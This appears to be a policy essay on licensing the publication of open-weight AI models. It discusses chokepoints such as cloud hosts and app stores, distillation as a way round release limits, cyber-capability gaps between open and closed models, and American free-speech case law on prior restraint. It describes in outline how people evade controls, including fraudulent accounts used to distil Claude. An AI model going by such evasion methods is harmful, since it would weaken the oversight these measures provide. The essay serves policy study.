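Khawam's point about chokepoints applies most clearly to the chips that large models need. Governments can also regulate the companies that host, distribute or buy models.

#### Cloud hosts

A company that offers an open model as a service can monitor its customers the way any other model host can. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which recommends ending export controls that don't achieve their aims, argues that firms providing access are often best placed to detect and stop abuse. A government could license these firms or require them to keep particular safeguards on particular models.

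Other cloud companies rent out machines without choosing the software. They know who pays and how heavily each customer uses the chips, but not necessarily which model is running. To enforce a ban on one model, they would have to inspect customers' files or ask customers to declare what they run. Businesses with confidential data would object to inspection, and dishonest customers could lie about what they run.

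Rules for hosts could also pressure foreign developers. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's free models to Huawei's strategy in telecommunications, in which the seller profits from customers' dependence on the products around the free one. If a large country barred a developer's cloud service, a developer that gives away weights to win cloud customers would lose much more than one that only wants its model to spread.

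#### Repositories and app stores

Hugging Face is an American company, so the United States could order it to remove a model or to check who downloads it. Either order would stop many casual users, and programmers whose software downloads the model automatically would notice at once. Determined users could still get the model from foreign repositories, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, or from people who already had the file.

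App stores control the distribution of apps, which are separate from model weights. In February 2025 DeepSeek suspended downloads of its app in South Korea after the country's privacy regulator raised concerns, but this did not affect its published weights. People who already had the app could keep using it, the website still worked, and downloads resumed in April. An app store could also reject apps that contain a banned model, but people can install software on most personal computers without using a store.

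#### Government buyers and regulated industries

A government can refuse to buy products built on certain models and require suppliers to declare which models they use. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government devices in February 2025. A supplier that lies about its model risks losing the contract, which may be worth far more than any fine. After the discoveries about Cursor and Rakuten, a careful buyer would also want the right to inspect the weights.

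Banks, hospitals and power companies already answer to regulators who know where to find them, can examine their records and can impose serious penalties. In 2011, for example, American bank supervisors told banks to keep an inventory of the models they used. The supervisors had statistical models such as credit scores in mind, but an inventory could also list open-weight AI models.

All these controls work best on organisations that operate openly. They could keep an unsafe model out of a bank's lending decisions or a hospital's records. They would do less to stop someone from using a model to attack the hospital, because the attacker needs no government contract and may not need a hosting company.

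### Publication abroad

Chinese developers make most of the strongest open models, and an American release licence would not bind them. The licence would also have to cover private transfers of weights abroad as well as publication. Otherwise, an American company could send unpublished weights to a foreign partner without permission, and the partner could publish them.

An article in Tech Policy Press argues that mandatory safety reviews will be ineffective unless governments also ban dangerous models that fail them. It also quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who objects that published weights spread around the world within minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. His objection is mostly right for small models but too strong for large ones, because a criminal who downloads a model like K3 still needs access to enough computing power to run it.

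China could reduce the supply of open models, as its October draft suggests. In August, Webster (2026) warned in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* against treating President Xi's praise of open source as a final decision. A Chinese regulation on generative AI, for example, gives development and security equal emphasis. An American licence would work much better if China also restricted releases, but the United States cannot count on that.

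### Distillation

Distillation is another way to get round a release licence. If a regulator lets a developer host a model but not publish it, a customer abroad could train another model on the hosted model's answers and publish that one without applying to the regulator.

DeepSeek's small models show how much distillation can transfer. DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, has 671 billion weights, which take up about 336 gigabytes at 4 bits each. DeepSeek used R1 to prepare about 800,000 training examples for smaller models, including a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 32 billion weights. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek's version scored 62 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 47 per cent for Alibaba's own version. Four months later, a model with 8 billion weights, trained on the output of an updated R1, scored 61 per cent.

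Distillation can therefore give a model that runs on a home computer some of a large model's ability. The results do not prove that the small models matched R1 at everything, since one science test covers only a narrow range of skills. DeepSeek also had an advantage over an outside customer because it could train on R1's full reasoning, while providers of closed models often show users only a summary of the model's reasoning.

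A provider can try to detect distillation by looking at how customers use its model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, no more than a busy programmer might make, so a provider has to look for patterns across accounts. Closing the accounts prevents further copying, but their operators keep the answers they already have.

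A licence for hosts could require them to verify customers' identities and share information about suspicious accounts. This would make distillation slower and more expensive, but identity checks would exclude some honest users, and a foreign developer could still pay someone with a valid identity to collect the model's answers.

Tech Policy Press's article adds that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards through distillation, or through fine-tuning where the provider allows it. It concludes that the risk of removal does not excuse open developers from building safeguards. This is reasonable, although only a closed model's provider has a chance to notice attempts at removal and intervene.

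### What a few months could be worth

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyberattacks. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The higher figure comes from longer attacks on simulated networks. One network had about 20 machines, and attacking it required 32 steps, which AISI thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier.

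AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. The networks also had no active defenders, so success there does not prove that a model could break into a well-protected company. But the testers did not try to get the best performance from the open models, so they probably underestimated them slightly.

The cost of running these models would deter few attackers. A long attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 at advertised prices, compared with $85 for either Claude model. An attempt with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19, but it got less far.

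During the gap, defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws. The R Street Institute notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos, announced in April 2026, found hundreds of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and decades-old flaws in the operating system OpenBSD and the video program FFmpeg. The software's users still have to install the repairs to be protected.

A delay of several months could be enough to protect software that is updated quickly, but do little for equipment that is seldom updated. If half the remaining vulnerable machines get a repair every h months, the share still vulnerable after d months is 2^(−d/h). For a browser that updates itself, h might be one month, and about 6 per cent of machines would still be vulnerable after four months and 1 per cent after seven. For hospital equipment that staff seldom update, h might be a year, and 79 per cent would still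 be vulnerable after four months and 67 per cent after seven.

Open models already lag behind the best closed ones without a release licence, mainly because the leading developers keep their best models closed. The only benefit of a licence would be any extra delay it caused. If an American company wanted to publish a model as good as the best closed one, refusing it a licence might delay public access to that level of capability by four to seven months, until a foreign open model caught up.

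The extra delay could be longer if foreign developers would otherwise have learned from the American weights. Epoch AI found that since 2023 Chinese models had trailed American ones across a range of abilities by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. AISI cautioned that its estimate does not predict how soon open models will match the unusually large advances in cyber ability by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. At the usual lag, open models would have matched them between August and November.

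## Would American courts allow a licence to publish weights?

No American court has decided whether the government may require a licence to publish model weights. The closest rulings concern encryption source code, and they conflict. If weights count as speech under the First Amendment, a licensing requirement could survive only if officials had to decide quickly and defend any refusal in court. Congress would have much more freedom to design the system if weights did not count as speech.

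### Prior restraint

A prior restraint is a legal bar that stops something from being published, rather than a penalty for publishing it. The classic example is a requirement to get a licence before printing. England's Licensing Act of 1662 required official approval before anyone could print a book, and limited how many people could run a printing business. Parliament let the Act lapse in 1695. In the 1760s the jurist William Blackstone defined freedom of the press as the absence of such restraints, and American courts later adopted much of his view.

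A penalty after publication also discourages people from publishing, but the public gets to see the work, and a court decides whether it was unlawful. Under a licensing requirement, one official can block publication before any judge has reviewed the work.

The Supreme Court has never banned licences for speech outright. The leading case on what they must include is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film called *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore theatre without first submitting it to the state's board of censors. Maryland admitted that the board would have approved the film, but convicted him anyway. The Court overturned the conviction because the licensing system lacked three safeguards:

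- The censor must carry the burden of proving that the Constitution does not protect the film.
- Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either issue the licence or go to court to stop the showing. Any ban before the court rules must be as brief as possible.
- The court must reach a final decision promptly.

Maryland's board had no deadline, and if it refused a film, the exhibitor had to sue. In the only reported case that gave the timing, the first ruling took four months and the final one six. Maryland's highest court had overturned the board in every reported case, so the board had repeatedly kept films from audiences without good legal grounds.

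Three years later, in *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack*, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a system that gave officials 50 to 57 days before they had to go to court. But the Court had accepted in *Freedman* that the right deadline depends on the industry. Film distributors schedule releases well in advance, so they could submit a film early. AI developers could sometimes do the same, although Moonshot announced Kimi K3 only 11 days before publishing its weights.

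### Why broadcasting was different

American broadcasters have always needed licences, and the Supreme Court has accepted this because frequencies are scarce. In *NBC v. United States* (1943), the network challenged FCC rules on contracts between networks and stations. Justice Frankfurter reasoned that, given the scarcity of frequencies, refusing someone a licence did not in itself violate free speech. He added that the case would be very different if the FCC chose between applicants by their political views.

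*Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969) went further. A Pennsylvania station had broadcast an attack on the journalist Fred Cook and refused him free time to reply. The Court upheld the FCC rules that required the station to give him that time. In 1974 the Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a similar right of reply in newspapers.

Weights are not scarce in the way radio frequencies are, since one developer's release doesn't interfere with another's. In 1997 the Supreme Court refused to give the government as much leeway to regulate speech on the internet as it has over broadcasting, partly because the internet had room for almost unlimited communication.

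The scarcity argument probably would not support licensing AI chips either, because a shortage of chips is an economic problem. In a 1994 case about cable television, the Court explained that broadcasting's special treatment rested on the physics of radio signals, not the economics of the market. Printing presses are also in limited supply in this economic sense.

A licence for large-scale computing may not need that argument. The government can apply general business laws to newspapers, and a limit on chips or data centres could apply whatever the computers were doing. A limit that singled out speech would be more open to challenge. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell mainly on a few large newspapers. A threshold for all heavy computing would therefore be legally safer than one that applied only to training language models.

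A broadcast station needs a licence to use its frequency, but it does not submit each programme for approval, and the Communications Act forbids the FCC to censor programmes. Requiring a licence for each model release would look more like Maryland's film censorship system, in which a board had to approve each film before it could be shown.

### The encryption cases

The three lawsuits over the encryption export rules ended in different ways.

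Philip Karn sued over the disk of code from Bruce Schneier's textbook, and in March 1996 a federal trial judge in Washington ruled against him. The judge assumed, without deciding, that the code was speech, and upheld the rule because it was aimed at what people abroad could do with the code rather than at the ideas in it. The government then moved control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department, and the appeal court sent the case back without ruling on free speech. The trial judge's decision does not bind other courts.

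Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption method called Snuffle as a doctoral student. He described it in an academic paper and in source code, and later wrote instructions in English that translated the code almost line by line. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export all three. After he sued, it exempted the paper.

Bernstein won in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). Two of the three judges held that the licence requirement for encryption source code was an unlawful prior restraint. They reasoned that programmers write source code for people to read, and that a computer cannot use it until another program translates it into object code. Cryptographers used it to express scientific ideas, much as other scientists use equations.

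The licensing system also failed on procedure. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy, and the judges thought this hardly limited the officials' discretion. They compared it to a rule, rejected by the Supreme Court in 1988, that let a mayor refuse permits for newspaper racks in the "public interest". The FCC still awards radio licences under a "public interest" test, so copying the radio statute would be a poor way to license weights.

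Officials had 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the President, but there was no deadline once they had referred it, and no court could review the final decision. The judges also rejected the idea that a rule limited to exports burdened speech less, because the right at stake was Bernstein's right to speak, not a foreigner's right to listen. The same reasoning would apply to an American developer whom Commerce barred from posting weights where foreigners could download them.

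Bernstein's victory did not last. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case with a larger panel and withdrew the opinion. Before the rehearing, the government relaxed the rules, and in April 2000 the case went back to the trial court. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too strict, but he lost in 2003 because he lacked standing, the personal stake needed to sue. The 1999 opinion binds no court, though other judges may find it persuasive.

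Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read either. But it added that courts should consider what encryption code does when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. The court sent the case back because the export rules had changed, without deciding whether the licence requirement was lawful. *Junger* is binding in only four states (Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee). It covers source code but not weights, which are calculated by a computer rather than written by people.

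### Are weights speech?

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms developers use to train a model but not the weights. Engineers write and read the algorithms and discuss them with each other. Nobody discusses trillions of weights one at a time, and even specialists largely don't understand how the weights produce a model's answers. On this view, weights are instructions to a machine, like object code.

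Mark and Scher write that the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code in *Bernstein*, but the ruling concerned source code and left object code undecided. A better precedent is *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), which they mention only briefly. It concerned software that generated signals to buy and sell currency futures. The Second Circuit held that the signals, as the company sold them, were not protected speech because customers were supposed to follow them mechanically.

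The other side can reply that something can count as speech even if people can't read it. Nobody reads the grooves of a vinyl record, but a law requiring official approval of every record would plainly be a prior restraint. Developers choose what a model learns from and how it should respond to questions, such as one about abortion. Many also publish weights so that other researchers can study them.

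The comparison with a record is imperfect, because a record holds a particular performance while a model produces text that its developer never wrote or imagined. In that respect a model is closer to a printing press. Yet this does not clearly help the government, because the English system that Blackstone condemned included control over who could own a press. Mark and Scher themselves think that what people write with a model's help is probably protected as their own speech. Withholding the model would take away one means of producing that speech.

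A court could reasonably take a middle course, as the Second Circuit did in 2001 in a case about a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. The court accepted that computer code could be speech but upheld an order against posting the program, because the order was aimed at what the program did. Mark and Scher list several later cases in which judges upheld restrictions on software, including files for 3D-printed guns, for similar reasons. These cases suggest that a court would not strike down a licence merely because it considered weights to be speech. But they mostly concerned bans on particular kinds of software, not systems in which an official reviewed each release.

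### What a lawful licence might need

Mark and Scher doubt that weights are speech, but they would plan for courts to disagree. If courts do, a limit on releasing models would be what Mark and Scher call an administrative prior restraint. Courts may allow such a restraint if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and court review, and if the government has to justify a refusal. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights are speech and would build First Amendment protections into any licensing system either way.

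This advice is sensible because the safeguards would be useful even if no court required them. Published criteria would make it harder for officials to favour a political ally's model or punish a critic. In August 2026 a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic by labelling it a supply chain risk, according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). The Pentagon acted after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance.

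However, the safeguards are hard to reconcile with the licensing that Mark and Scher describe. They model it on drug and aircraft approval, where the company has to show that its product is safe, whereas *Freedman* puts the burden of proof on the government. The difference would matter most when tests of a model were inconclusive, because the developer could then release the weights under *Freedman* but not under the drug rule.

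Speed is another difficulty. The *Freedman* opinion recommends a New York procedure for obscene books, in which a hearing took place one day after both sides had set out their case and the judge ruled within two days of the hearing's end. A judge could read a book in that time, but might struggle to evaluate secret evidence about a model's hacking ability. The government could ask for more time because nobody can take back weights once they are published. A 30-day review, like the one in the voluntary system for frontier models, would be easier to defend than one lasting several months.

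How much the government would have to prove also depends on what it tests models for. Mark and Scher explain that courts are more lenient towards "content-neutral" rules, which apply whatever the speaker says. Such a rule only has to be substantially related to an important purpose, and the *Freedman* safeguards may not apply. In 2002, for example, the Supreme Court did not require them for permits to hold large events in Chicago's parks. A rule that depends on content has to be narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose. Testing whether a model can break into a computer network looks like a test of what it does, but testing whether it will explain how to make a biological weapon means judging its words.

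Mark and Scher think a release licence could pass even the stricter test. Their main example is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching foreign terrorist groups how to resolve conflicts peacefully, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. The comparison is weaker than they suggest, because the ban covered help given directly to listed groups, and the Court stressed that people could still speak independently in the groups' favour. A developer who publishes weights for everyone is not working with a terrorist group, even if such a group downloads them.

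A complete ban on publishing particular research would be harder to justify than a licence. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979, however, a trial judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped that case after another newspaper published a letter containing similar information. The government would face the same problem if it went to court over weights already on a foreign website.

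### The suit over Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 had few of these safeguards. It set no deadline for restoring access and did not require the government to prove its case to a judge.

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the United States on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. It had built its product on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. It asked the court to cancel the order and described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic did not join the suit.

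Legion argued mainly that the government had exceeded its statutory powers. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) lists the laws it relied on as the Export Control Reform Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (the basis for many American sanctions) and the Administrative Procedure Act. The claim under the Administrative Procedure Act would have been difficult, because Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the ordinary rules on court review of agencies. Courts can still hear claims that an agency violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers.

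One of Legion's arguments resembled a free speech claim. The emergency powers act does not let the President restrict "informational materials", such as books and films, and Legion argued that the models were such materials. But Commerce had relied on export law, and as Harvard Law Review points out, the export regulations have no identical limit. They do exempt published software, which might have helped Legion if a court had accepted that a model available to hundreds of millions of people was "published". But nobody outside Anthropic could download Fable 5's weights.

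The court never ruled on any of this. Legion dropped the suit after Commerce lifted the restrictions, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about "whether a federal agency can shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning".

The government had also changed the encryption rules before the appeal courts could settle Bernstein's and Junger's cases. It may have had good reasons each time, but as a result officials can use a doubtful power for weeks or years without a binding ruling on it. A developer whom Commerce stopped from publishing weights would have a stronger free speech claim than Legion, which was only a customer of a hosted service.

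### Would Congress have to act first?

A general licence to publish weights would probably need an act of Congress. Mark and Scher argue that no existing agency has the power to create such a licence. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides a question of great economic or political importance, and licensing AI models would surely be such a question. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges also no longer defer to an agency's own reading of an unclear statute.

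President Biden based the reporting rules in his 2023 executive order on the Defense Production Act. Mark and Scher consider that law a poor basis for restricting models, because Congress wrote it to secure supplies for national defence. Nobody challenged the order in court while it was in force.

Export law is the main exception to their argument. It already lets the Commerce Department license technology exports, and in the 1990s the encryption rules treated posting code on the internet as an export unless the developer took steps to keep foreigners from accessing it. Commerce could try to do the same with weights. Judges might also be more lenient in national security cases. Justice Brett Kavanaugh noted in 2025 that the Supreme Court had not applied the major questions doctrine to national security or foreign policy. Even so, a court might doubt that Congress meant an export statute to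 control what Americans publish to each other.

A new statute would not be enough if the agency took too long to write its rules. In the process Mark and Scher describe, the White House reviews a draft for up to 90 days, the public has 30 to 60 days to comment, and the White House reviews the final version for up to another 90 days. That could take seven or eight months, not counting the time to write the rules and answer the comments. Open models, at their recent pace, might by then have caught up with the closed ones that prompted the rules. Congress could shorten the process, and agencies can skip public comment for some military, foreign affairs and emergency rules.

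The European Convention on Human Rights does not forbid prior restraints, but judges examine them closely and ask whether they are proportionate. Chinese courts cannot strike down a national licensing law for violating free speech.
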